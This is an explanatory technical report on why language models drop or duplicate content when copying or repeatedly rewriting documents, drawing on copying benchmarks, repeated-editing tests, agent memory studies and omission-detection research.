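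## When the model cannot copy the data exactly

Some shortening may occur because the model cannot reliably copy the data. Even if the product passes all 200 rows of the technician's table to the model and training has not made it tend to be brief, the model can lose its place in the source and omit rows. In that case, a firmer instruction to return everything is unlikely to help.

### How a transformer copies

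Almost all chat models are transformers, a type of neural network built around attention. Attention gives every earlier token a weight, and the tokens with the highest weights most influence the scores for the next token. A transformer has no separate copy function, so it reproduces a document the same way it writes any other text.

One way to find the next token is to search the source for the last few tokens written and see what follows them there. Researchers call the attention components that do this induction heads. The method works well if those few tokens occur only once in the source, but they may occur more often:

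```
position   1  2  3  4  5  6  7
source     A  B  C  A  B  D  E
```

Suppose the source is A B C A B D E and the model has written A B. If attention settles on the second A B in the source instead of the first, the model continues with D and E, reaches the end of the source and stops. Its output, A B D E, is missing three of the seven items. Everything it wrote is correct and in the right order, so precision is 1.0, while recall is 4 ÷ 7, or about 0.57. The output also ends with the last item of the source, so it looks finished.

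The same mechanism can make the output too long. If the model has correctly written A B C A B and attention settles on the first A B, it writes C again. The result could be A B C A B C A B D E, with three items duplicated, or a loop that repeats them many times.

A longer match removes some of this ambiguity. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the match as the longest stretch of recent output that also appears in the source, and lists every source position that could come next. After A B, the longest match has two items, and the next item could be at position 3 or 6. After A B C A B, the match has five items and only position 6 remains. A model that used the longest match would therefore avoid the duplication, but it could still make the omission because A B alone fits both places.

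The model could avoid both errors by using position instead of content, so that it always writes the third item third. But most leading models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which represents how far apart two tokens are. Each token in a copy is seven places after its original if the source has seven tokens, and 10,000 places after if it has 10,000, plus a few for the text in between. The model therefore can't learn one fixed distance and has to work out the right one for each source.

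*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with a single layer can't exactly copy every string of zeros and ones, even if the strings have at most five symbols. The proof applies to RoPE and any other position encoding that represents only distances. The paper also proves that two layers with RoPE are enough, up to a length that depends on the size of the model's parameters. Commercial models have many more layers, so their design doesn't rule out exact copying. Whether a model copies exactly depends on the method it learns in training.

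To find out how transformers copy text, researchers trained small ones to copy strings and examined their attention weights. Some weights pointed to the markers around the source string, which a model could use to work out positions. Others followed the pattern of an induction head. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a mixture of the two methods, which would explain why accuracy falls as the source gets longer or more repetitive.

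### Binary strings and lists of measurements

Wen and colleagues tested five commercial models in June 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. In the first task, the models had to copy a string made of only two symbols, between 128 and 4,095 symbols long. The researchers chose the encoding so that each symbol was one token, and turned off random sampling where the API allowed it.

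In some of the strings, each position had a 95 per cent chance of being one symbol and a 5 per cent chance of being the other. For the rest, the researchers started with one symbol and repeatedly placed a random symbol between two copies of the string so far. This can turn 1 into 101 and then 101 into 1011101. Such strings are especially hard to copy by matching content, because after writing 101, a model could match either the beginning of 1011101, where another 1 follows, or the end, where nothing follows.

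The second task was closer to office work. The models received a comma-separated list of 200, 300, 400 or 500 measurements and had to return it as a Python list. The measurements came from nine simulated physical signals, such as a pendulum or a triangular wave, and repeated exactly after two to ten values. The researchers compared only the numbers, so formatting differences didn't count as errors.

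Every model failed on a substantial share of the strings and lists. Accuracy fell as the input grew and was often well below 50 per cent on the longer inputs, though even the longest string would have filled only a small part of the models' context windows. However, an answer counted as correct only if every symbol matched. A copy that missed one number from a list of 500 would score zero, although its recall would be 0.998. The scores don't distinguish omissions from duplications or wrong values, so they show that copying is unreliable but not how often errors shorten the output.

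The researchers also tested the effect of repetition separately from length. They repeated a block of four to ten letters, using only a and b, until the string had 1,000 letters, then changed each letter with a fixed probability between 2 and 30 per cent. With four-letter blocks, a 2 per cent chance of change leaves 92 per cent of blocks intact (0.98 to the power of 4), while a 25 per cent chance leaves 32 per cent. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied less accurately when more blocks were intact, although every string had the same length.

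Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on complete copies of binary strings up to about 1,000 symbols long, but it still failed. They then changed how the model represents position. Their method, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row number and a column number, starting a new row after every line break. If a string is on one line and its copy is on the next, each copied symbol is one row below its original and at a fixed column offset, however long the string is.

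The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch with each method, then fine-tuned both models on the same binary strings. The fine-tuning data included strings with one common and one rare symbol, but no nested strings such as 1011101. The table shows the share of strings each model copied exactly.

| Length of string | Common and rare symbol, RoPE | Common and rare symbol, 2D-RoPE | Nested, RoPE | Nested, 2D-RoPE |
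|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 100% | 21.6% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 26.8% | 100% | 8.7% | 98.1% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 92.6% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 61.8% | 0% | 87.3% |

Both models saw copying examples of the same length, so the examples alone can't explain the difference. How a model represents position therefore seems to affect whether it learns to stop at the end of the source or at a familiar length. The two models scored similarly on common-sense questions, so better copying did not obviously weaken other abilities.

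The advantage might be smaller for a real table. The technician's source has 200 lines, so each copied line would be about 200 rows below the original, and that distance again depends on the length of the source. Converting the table to JSON also moves values to different columns. Wen and colleagues propose a version that learns its own rows and columns, but they tested it on strings and lists, not on tables like this one.

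### Repeated letters and the decision to stop

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, looked more closely at how copies end. They gave models strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. Some strings were random, some were runs of about 100 identical letters, and some repeated a single letter throughout. In the system prompt, they told the model to output only the string, character by character, with no explanation. They tested Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, the last two at two reasoning levels each.

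The models copied random strings almost perfectly, even though such strings have no meaning. On repetitive strings they sometimes failed badly, either writing far too much or stopping early. Qwen3.5 made both errors on strings of 300 identical letters, and in another case it returned nothing. Across all lengths, it gave empty answers for 43 of the 250 strings with long runs (17 per cent), 69 of the 250 strings of one repeated letter (28 per cent) and none of the 250 random strings.

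A string that repeats one letter shows why stopping is difficult. A tokenizer may turn 300 copies of the letter b into 75 identical tokens. After writing 74 of them, the model should write one more, and after 75 it should stop. But the last few tokens are the same in both cases, so the model can't tell whether to continue by matching them against the source. It needs some record of how far it has got.

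Guo and colleagues proved that some transformers eventually lose this record through rounding. A calculator that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 1 back to 1,000, so adding 1 repeatedly never changes the total. Similarly, one more repeated token eventually leaves the model's scores unchanged. If the model correctly wrote the last letter, it will then write another and continue until it runs out of room. The proof covers only transformers with very limited information about position. It doesn't cover RoPE, so it can't directly explain the failures of the commercial models.

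The researchers also trained small models only to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that limit, a model with RoPE copied 97 per cent of random strings, 81 per cent of strings with long runs and 26 per cent of one-letter strings, though the last figure varied greatly among the three training runs. These models had no preference training, and every training example was complete and ended in the right place, so their errors can't come from a learned preference for brevity.

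A smaller model with a better record of position made no errors at any length tested up to 2,000. It had four counters, which started again after 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions. Together, they distinguish 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 positions before the combinations repeat. The model copied random strings almost perfectly up to 5,000 letters, but at 5,008 its accuracy fell to 0.35 per cent. This drop, just after the combinations start to repeat, is strong evidence that the model used the counters to find its place.

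### Copying into a tool call

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested copying in a setting where no person reads the output. Dai and Fan gave two models a sequence of identical items separated by a delimiter, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between. The models had to call a tool named `record_sequence` and pass it a verbatim copy. Dai and Fan then compared the number of items in the tool call with the number in the prompt.

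One model copied accurately up to 420 items. Beyond that it dropped whole blocks, leaving its copies 50 to 200 items short. The other copied accurately up to 448 items and then duplicated material, adding as many as 475 extra items. Dai and Fan do not name the models when describing this test, but they give counting limits of 352 and 89 items, which match those of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

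At about two tokens per item, 420 items take up less than 1,000 tokens, far below the output limits of current models. A preference for short answers also can't explain the duplications. The omissions are harder to interpret because Gemini 3.7 Flash made no errors in the other direction. But they resemble its errors in counting, where it had nothing long to write. When asked how many items a sequence contained, it was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors beyond its limit. A problem with keeping track of repeated items could explain both results.

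A model could fail to copy the data exactly because it represents the source incorrectly while reading it, loses its place while writing, or doesn't recognise the end. Dai and Fan state that their test can't distinguish between these causes.

Distinct items caused much less trouble. In another test, the researchers gave three models, including these two, tables of up to 1,000 word–number pairs and asked for one entry. All three answered correctly at every table size tested. Finding one entry is easier than reproducing the whole table, but the result shows that a table's length alone does not prevent a model from finding the right row.

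### Telling the two explanations apart

If a model has learned to prefer brevity, its errors should shorten the output, and telling it to return everything should reduce them. If it can't keep track of its place in the source, its errors should sometimes shorten the output and sometimes lengthen it, mostly where the source repeats itself, and the instruction should make little difference. The table lists each explanation's predictions.

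| Observation or change | Failure to copy | Preference for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the errors | items missing or duplicated | items missing |
| More repetition, same length | more errors | little change, unless the model treats repeats as redundant |
| Longer source | more errors | more omissions |
| Explicit request for every item | little change | fewer omissions |
| Unique number added to each row | fewer errors | little change |
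| Placeholders and paraphrases | unlikely | likely |

Length does little to distinguish an inability to copy from a learned tendency to shorten, because a stopping point learned from short training examples would also cause more losses in longer documents. Repetition is more informative but not decisive. A model that has learned to avoid redundancy might write the first few of 300 identical rows and omit the rest, much as a person would write "and so on". Whether the output is too long or too short is better evidence, particularly when the same model makes both errors. Qwen3.5 wrote too many letters for one string of 300 identical letters and too few for another, which a general preference for brevity can't explain.

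None of these studies varied the instructions to see whether copying became more accurate. Guo and colleagues' prompt demanded the exact string, and Qwen3.5 still failed, but they tested no weaker prompt for comparison. Dai and Fan found no prompt that raised the counting limit above what the plain request achieved. By contrast, GPT-4o wrote a much longer essay when Ma and Liu asked it to be exhaustive, although their comparison did not isolate the effect of the instruction.

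Weak copying also can't explain all the early complaints about ChatGPT. Some answers, such as the spreadsheet template and the placeholder comments in code, replaced content with a description of what was missing. Matching the wrong place in a source would not produce such descriptions, so they suggest learned behaviour or an instruction.

The two causes could also act together. Zhang, Gao and colleagues measured the gap between the score of the correct source token and that of its strongest competitor in Qwen3-8B. The gap was usually large when the model copied correctly, and errors were concentrated where it was close to zero. Suppose training has raised the score of the end-of-turn token by 0.5. The model still continues if the next row would otherwise lead by 5 points, but it stops if repetition has reduced that lead to 0.3. A slight preference for brevity would then make the model omit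 data only where the lead was already small.

### How far the tests resemble real documents

Most documents are easier to copy than these strings. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible sequences of four lowercase letters. In a random string of 3,000 letters, the chance that a given four-letter sequence occurs again is less than 1 per cent. With only two symbols, there are 16 possible sequences of length four, and each occurs about 60 times in a random string of 1,000 symbols. A match would need to cover 19 binary symbols to be as distinctive as four letters.

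Ordinary prose resembles the random letters in this respect, because a sequence of eight or ten words rarely occurs twice in the same document. The tests on repeated strings give little reason to expect a model to lose its place in an essay or a letter. Contracts and forms are riskier because they often repeat whole clauses. Program code is also riskier, because several functions may begin with the same lines.

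Zhang, Gao and colleagues asked models to return exact passages from real contracts, scientific articles and Python programs, and also tested random strings that looked like security keys. Their main experiments used three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B. Errors were frequent and took two main forms. Some models replaced a correct token with a plausible wrong one (corruption), and others continued past the end of the requested passage. Early experiments also produced truncated passages, but this kind of loss was not a main form of error.

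These results may understate how often weak copying shortens a document. The models had to extract a passage from a longer text, so more text always followed the correct stopping point. When a user wants the whole document back, no source text follows the last line, so an error in finding the end is more likely to leave something out. The researchers' proposed method, which adjusts a model's scores while it copies, increased exact matches on both real and random text. This suggests that copying errors in the two kinds of text have at least partly the same cause.

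Of the tests by Wen and colleagues, the Python lists are closest to real data, but their values repeat exactly every few entries. Real measurements usually contain noise, and the test with altered letters suggests that irregularities make copying easier. A temperature log could still be hard to copy if the room stays at 21.0 degrees all night and the log gives no times. After writing 60 identical readings, a model would have little in the text to show whether it had reached the 60th or the 80th.

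In the technician's table, each row has a unique inventory number. After writing number 0150, the model can find that number in the source and continue from there. But the maintenance note at the end of a row may be longer than the stretch of text that attention matches. Suppose that rows 150 and 200 end with the same 30-word note. If the model matches only the last 20 words, it may continue from the end of row 200, where the table ends, and close the file. Rows 151 to 200 would then be missing, just as they would be if the model had stopped out of a preference for brevity.

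The position of a gap is therefore weak evidence about its cause. A researcher could learn more by changing the note in row 200 while keeping the table almost the same length, then repeating the request many times. If the model then returned all 200 rows much more often, the repeated note would be the likely cause.

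## How losses build up when a document is rewritten repeatedly

Suppose that the technician's first JSON file is complete, and the hospital then wants a series of changes, such as a new field, another date format and prices in a different currency. Each time, the technician pastes the latest file into the chat and asks for the whole file back. If the model keeps 98 per cent of the rows, the first rewrite loses four of the 200. The next rewrite starts from 196 rows, and the model can't restore the other four because they are no longer in its source. After *n* rewrites, the share of the original that remains is:

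share remaining = *r*^*n*, where *r* is the share that each rewrite keeps

With *r* = 0.98 and *n* = 20, the fraction remaining is 0.67, or about 134 of the 200 rows. A third of the table is gone, although no single rewrite lost more than four rows. To keep 98 per cent of the rows after 20 rewrites, the model would have to keep 99.9 per cent each time, losing about one row every five rewrites.

The formula assumes that every rewrite loses the same share. Tests of real models show much less even losses.

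### Ten edits and their reversals

Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied repeated rewriting with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark they published in April 2026. It contains 310 work environments, about six for each of 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the tasks don't require.

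Every task consists of an instruction and its reverse. In one task, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, it receives those files and merges them into one ledger in date order. The researchers compare the merged ledger with the original, so they don't need a correct answer for the split. If the model drops an entry during the split, it can't restore that entry in the merge.

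A program then breaks the original and the restored document into items, such as ledger entries, and calculates a reconstruction score from 0 to 100. Each domain has its own program. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40 per cent of the score and tips for 20. Changing 200 g to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, since the meaning is the same. The researchers tested the programs by deleting parts of documents. If they removed *K* of *N* parts, the score had to fall to 100 × (1 − *K*/*N*) or lower. By that rule, the technician's file with 50 of its 200 rows missing could score at most 75.

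An edit and its reversal count as two interactions. The researchers ran ten such pairs in a row on each document, always passing on the latest version. The table shows the average scores of six of the 19 models. The last column shows the formula's prediction if every pair keeps the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Formula's prediction for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
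| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | under 1 |

On average, the 19 models lost about half of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best final score and GPT-5 Nano had the worst, at 10.0. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain for which most models were ready (17 of the 19).

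GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were almost 16 points apart after 20, so a test with a single edit would have missed much of the difference.

The method can't show whether the edit or its reversal caused a loss. It could also overrate a model that makes only part of an edit, because a smaller change is easier to reverse. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps. It classified 93.8 per cent of them as full or partial attempts to follow the instruction. In 16.7 per cent the attempt was only partial, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

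### A few large failures

All six models in the table retained more than the formula predicted, partly because some documents lose more than others. Suppose that half of the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 4 per cent in each rewrite. The average loss in the first rewrite is 2 per cent, so the formula predicts that 67 per cent will remain after 20 rewrites. The actual average is 72 per cent, because half of the documents are still intact.

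Repeating tasks also limited the losses. Most environments had fewer than ten tasks, so the models repeated some of them. In a separate experiment, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat one edit and its reversal ten times. Its score fell from 94.0 to 87.1, compared with a fall from 94.7 to 66.9 when the edits to the same set of documents varied. Repeating an edit seems to do little further damage after the first time, whereas a new kind of edit brings new errors. Even so, over 100 interactions with repeated tasks, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 and was still declining.

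The losses were also uneven over time. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as an edit and reversal that together lower the score by at least 10 points. These failures account for at least 80 per cent of the total loss in every model.

| Model | Runs with a critical failure by interaction 2 | By interaction 20 | Share of all loss from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
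| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

Few of Gemini's documents therefore scored close to its average of 80.9. Critical failures occurred in 38 per cent of its runs and lowered the score by an average of about 50 points in those runs. Averaged over all runs, they lowered it by 19.2 points, while smaller errors lowered it by only about 3. Stronger models had critical failures later and in fewer runs, which accounts for most of their advantage.

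With this pattern, the technician might get several complete versions of the file and then one missing 60 rows, rather than losing four rows at a time. Checking the early versions would then give little assurance about the later ones.

### The size and type of document

Documents in the main experiment were shorter than the technician's JSON file, which takes about 10,000 tokens. To measure the effect of size, Laban and colleagues took a document of about that length from each of five domains: accounting, calendars, playlists, satellites and spreadsheets. They removed entries to make shorter versions, then asked GPT-5.4 to make the same edits at every size, without any unrelated documents.

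| Document size | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. All five documents were lists of entries, so this experiment resembles the technician's task more closely than the full benchmark does. But the individual scores are imprecise because there were only five documents at each size. For example, the 6,000-token versions scored 98.7 after two interactions, higher than the 1,000-token versions.

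Unrelated material in the context also increased the losses. When the researchers removed it from the main experiment, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8. After two interactions, the difference was only 0.4 points.

GPT-5.2 did slightly better on documents that repeated many five-word sequences and slightly worse on ordinary prose. Repetition caused errors in the copying tests, but those tests repeated whole items, such as the same letter 300 times. In a structured record, the field names repeat but the values usually differ, so a model can still tell one entry from the next. The technician's table is like this, apart from any identical maintenance notes.

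The type of edit also mattered. Splitting and merging files, or sorting entries into classes, tended to lower GPT-5.2's score, while local changes to the text tended to raise it. The correlations were weak (at most 0.08 in either direction), but they fit with how entries can go missing. When a model distributes 200 rows among several files, it loses any row it doesn't assign to a file.

### How much of the loss is deletion

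Laban and colleagues separated deletion from corruption by counting items before and after. With the score expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1, the calculation is:

coverage = items after ÷ items before, but at most 1

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

Deletion and corruption add up to the whole loss, which is 1 − score. If the technician's file came back with 180 of 200 rows and a score of 0.75, coverage would be 0.90, deletion 0.10 and corruption 0.15, so deletion would account for 40 per cent of the loss. The researchers applied this breakdown to the 38 domains where counting items is meaningful.

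Deletion accounted for 70 to 73 per cent of the loss in GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the weakest models, but only 22 to 27 per cent in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude models also lost less overall, so the gap in missing content is wider than the gap between these shares. If the same split held in all 52 domains, GPT-4o would have lost about 60 points to deletion over 20 interactions, and Claude Opus 4.6 would have lost six or seven.

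This is evidence that shortening is not the main fault of newer models, at least in editing. Someone who checked only whether Opus had returned every item would miss about three-quarters of the damage. But six or seven points would still correspond to 12 to 15 missing rows in a 200-row table.

Counting items can miss omissions such as a shortened entry. Laban and colleagues made a second estimate by labelling individual failures with one of 11 types. They classified two of these, content loss and truncation, as deletion. Deletion made up 35 per cent of all failures, ranging from 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat.

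Corruption predominates in the Claude models under both methods, but the results differ for GPT-4o. This is probably because the labels count every failure equally, although one deletion can remove most of a document while a wrong number affects a single entry. The labels may also undercount shortening, because one of the nine types classified as corruption, "templated completion", may include placeholders, which are a form of shortening.

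### The same edits with tools

In the main experiment, the models had to write out every file in full. A model with tools could instead change only the relevant passage, which should protect the rest of the document. Laban and colleagues tested this by giving four GPT models a basic harness, which is software that lets a model call tools. The models could read, write and delete files, run Python code, and signal that they had finished.

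| Model | Score after 20 interactions, without tools | With tools | Edits made only by writing files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 75% |

All four models did worse with tools, by about six points on average, even though the harness let them ignore unrelated documents, most of which they never opened. The researchers point out that the models read two to five times as many input tokens with tools, and that long inputs tend to reduce accuracy. The researchers had also excluded tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so running code was less useful.

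The design of the tools probably matters too. The file-writing tool replaced the entire file, and the harness had no equivalent of Aider's search/replace blocks. A model could change one passage and leave the rest alone only by writing Python code. GPT-4.1 made three-quarters of its edits solely by writing whole files, and each rewrite could lose any entry. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tools that restrict a model to small edits.

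Laban and colleagues caution that the system they tested was not an optimised, state-of-the-art one. They repeated this point in May 2026 in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, where they describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human supervision. They argue that commercial systems can reduce such losses with verification steps and specialised tools, but they report no new measurements of the reduction. The post gives the loss for strong models as 19 to 34 per cent over 20 interactions, and for Python files as less than 1 per cent on average.

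The scores will also go out of date quickly. The GPT-4o version in the test, released in November 2024, had a final score of 14.7, while GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 71.5. GPT-5.4 was the newest OpenAI model in the test, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra.

### Notes that a model rewrites for itself

Repeated rewriting also happens where no user sees it. An agent, a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, may keep notes. If the model rewrites all its notes after each task, it can lose old ones, just as it can during repeated compaction.

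*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme loss of this kind. An agent worked on AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated applications such as email, using Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model keeps notes of strategies and code as it works. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. In the next step the model rewrote them as 122 tokens, less than 1 per cent of their former length. Accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent achieved without notes. At a steady loss of 2 per cent per rewrite, the same reduction would have taken about 250 steps.

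Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They present it as a case study and do not say how often it happens. The notes also differ from a document that a user wants back unchanged, because the method involves some condensing. Accuracy is a poor measure of what was lost, since the full notes had raised it by only three points and most of their 18,282 tokens may have contributed little. Still, the case shows that a model can keep a long text through dozens of rewrites and then discard nearly all of it in the next.

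The paper's remedy, called ACE after its title, stores the notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has proved helpful or harmful. After a task, the model writes only a few new or revised entries, and ordinary software adds the new ones and updates the existing ones in place. Because the model never has to reproduce the full set of notes, it can't lose old entries by leaving them out of a rewrite.

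If each update changes two of 200 entries and the model mishandles 2 per cent of the entries it writes, 20 updates would damage about one entry. Rewriting all 200 each time would damage about 66. ACE doesn't remove the risk completely, because it also deletes entries that closely resemble others. It could mistake two similar notes about different devices for duplicates, much as happened with the repeated sentence about unisex names.

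In tests on agent tasks, ACE outperformed other methods by 10.6 per cent on average. ACE also includes a separate step for drawing lessons from mistakes, so this gain doesn't measure the benefit of itemised updates alone.

### A fact at the end of a growing summary

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tracked a single fact in an agent's memory until it disappeared. The study simulated a user who talked to an assistant over 50 sessions. In session 4, the user mentioned loyalty to an invented skincare brand, VelvetEssence, and never brought it up again. After every session, GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, combined its existing summary with the new conversation. The prompt told it to preserve the user's preferred brands verbatim.

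The summary also had a word budget of 2 per cent of the length of the conversations it covered. If a version exceeded the budget by more than 10 per cent, the model had to rewrite it once. If the rewrite was still too long, the software cut off the end.

| Session | Length of summary | Position of the brand |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 340 words | word 136 (40% of the way through) |
| 30 | 1,255 words | word 1,164 (93% of the way through) |
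| 35 | 1,470 words | missing |

Between sessions 8 and 30, the text before the fact grew from 136 words to 1,164, while the text after it shrank. In sessions 31 to 35, every version was too long even after the second attempt, and the software removed 159 to 630 words from the end. The fact was lost during those five sessions. When asked about the brand in session 35, the assistant answered "Not specified". In session 45, it named a different brand.

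The immediate cause was probably a form of hard truncation rather than the model selectively omitting the fact. But the next rewrite used the truncated summary as its source, so a later version could include everything in that source and end normally, with no sign that an earlier version had lost its ending.

Zhu and colleagues also selected eight facts for each of 18 simulated histories and checked whether these were still in the assistant's memory at session 50. The table shows the share of facts missing with each of four kinds of memory.

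| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary rewritten after every session | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Latest session in full, older ones summarised | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |
| Notebook of separate notes | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| Original conversations, searched when needed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Haiku 5.5 lost far more facts than the older Haiku 4.5 under both kinds of summary. The notebook worked much better with newer models, which supports the case for itemised updates. But the notebook had no word budget, so part of its advantage may come from having more room. Keeping the original conversations meant nothing was lost in storage, but as similar facts accumulated, the assistant more often failed to find the right one.

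Keeping separate notes did not preserve the skincare brand when GPT-4o mini maintained the notebook. The model first recorded VelvetEssence as a store rather than a brand, and by session 12 the assistant was naming a neighbour's favourite brand instead. Each update could add, change or delete any number of notes, and the one after session 24 deleted 86 and left five. But the model had to list the notes it was deleting, so the software could have detected the mass deletion and asked for confirmation, whereas a rewritten summary does not list what it leaves out.

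## How missing content is detected

If the technician's file gives a pump's price as 1,200 euros and the source table lists 2,100, a reviewer who compares the two rows will see the mistake. If the row is missing, the file has no entry to compare with the source.

Consider two ways of checking the 150-row file, each with ten lookups. In the first, the technician picks ten rows from the file and finds them in the source table. All ten match, as any ten would, because the file's precision is 1.0. In the second, the technician picks ten rows at random from the source and looks for them in the file. The first is there with probability 150/200. If it is, 149 of the other 199 source rows are also in the file, and so on. The probability that all ten are there is:

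150/200 × 149/199 × … × 141/191 ≈ 0.05

The second check therefore misses the gap only about 5 per cent of the time and takes no more work than the first, so a check for missing content has to start from the source.

The ten rows must be chosen at random, because the model dropped the end of the source and the first ten rows would all be in the file. Sampling works only for large gaps. If four rows were missing, ten random lookups would find the gap 19 per cent of the time, and the technician would need 105 lookups for a 95 per cent chance. If one row were missing, the technician would need 190, and it would make more sense to have a program look up all 200.

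### Asking a model what is missing

The technician could also give both versions to a second model and ask it to list the missing rows. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this by deleting about 10 per cent of the lines in a document, giving a model the original and the shortened version, and asking for exactly the deleted lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Tasks averaged about 5,000 tokens, including both versions. The researchers scored answers by F1 rather than recall alone, since a model could get perfect recall by listing every line of the original.

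They tested 14 models, some both with and without a reasoning stage before the answer. The table shows six of the results.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
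| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

The models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5 at finding lines from the Harry Potter books inserted into the poems, but scored 73.5, 30.2 and 32.8 at finding lines that had been removed.

Fu and colleagues suspect that attention causes the difference, since a deleted line leaves no tokens in the context to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap. Claude's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. These gains fit the explanation but do not establish it, because the marker also shows where each gap is, which would help any reader. Claude still scored only 64.9 on pull requests with every gap marked, so something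 else must also make that material difficult.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, mainly with poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can list a continuous missing stretch in one go, but must repeatedly find its place again when the gaps are scattered. The scoring may also contribute, because wrongly listing five lines as missing lowers precision much more when ten lines are missing than when 100 are. Either way, the technician's block of 50 rows is probably easier to find than four scattered rows, which random sampling is also likely to miss.

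Reasoning raised the scores of the two models tested with and without it by about 8 per cent on average, but it added about 8,000 tokens per task, more than both versions of the document together. Fu and colleagues suspect that some models were writing out the whole document again to find the gaps.

The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash first in June 2026. The models tested are now old, so the benchmark's scores may understate what current models can do.

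Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve all of these tasks in time proportional to the length of the document. The scores are a reason to use a program instead of a model for this comparison where possible.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Line-by-line comparison doesn't work when the output is not a copy. For example, some doctors use AI scribes to turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. To check these notes at scale, companies use a model as a judge, which reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges can find omissions. The lead author works for Composo, which runs such a judge in production.

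The researchers first needed notes with known omissions. Clinicians' notes could not serve as the standard, because all 98 that the researchers audited differed materially from their transcripts. The researchers therefore extracted the facts from each transcript, repaired the note to match them, and deleted the main statement of one fact from a copy of the repaired note. This produced 298 pairs. In another 202 pairs, they added or altered content instead.

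Facts were hard to remove completely. About a third of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed verification. In other pairs, the researchers deliberately left a fragment or a second mention of the fact.

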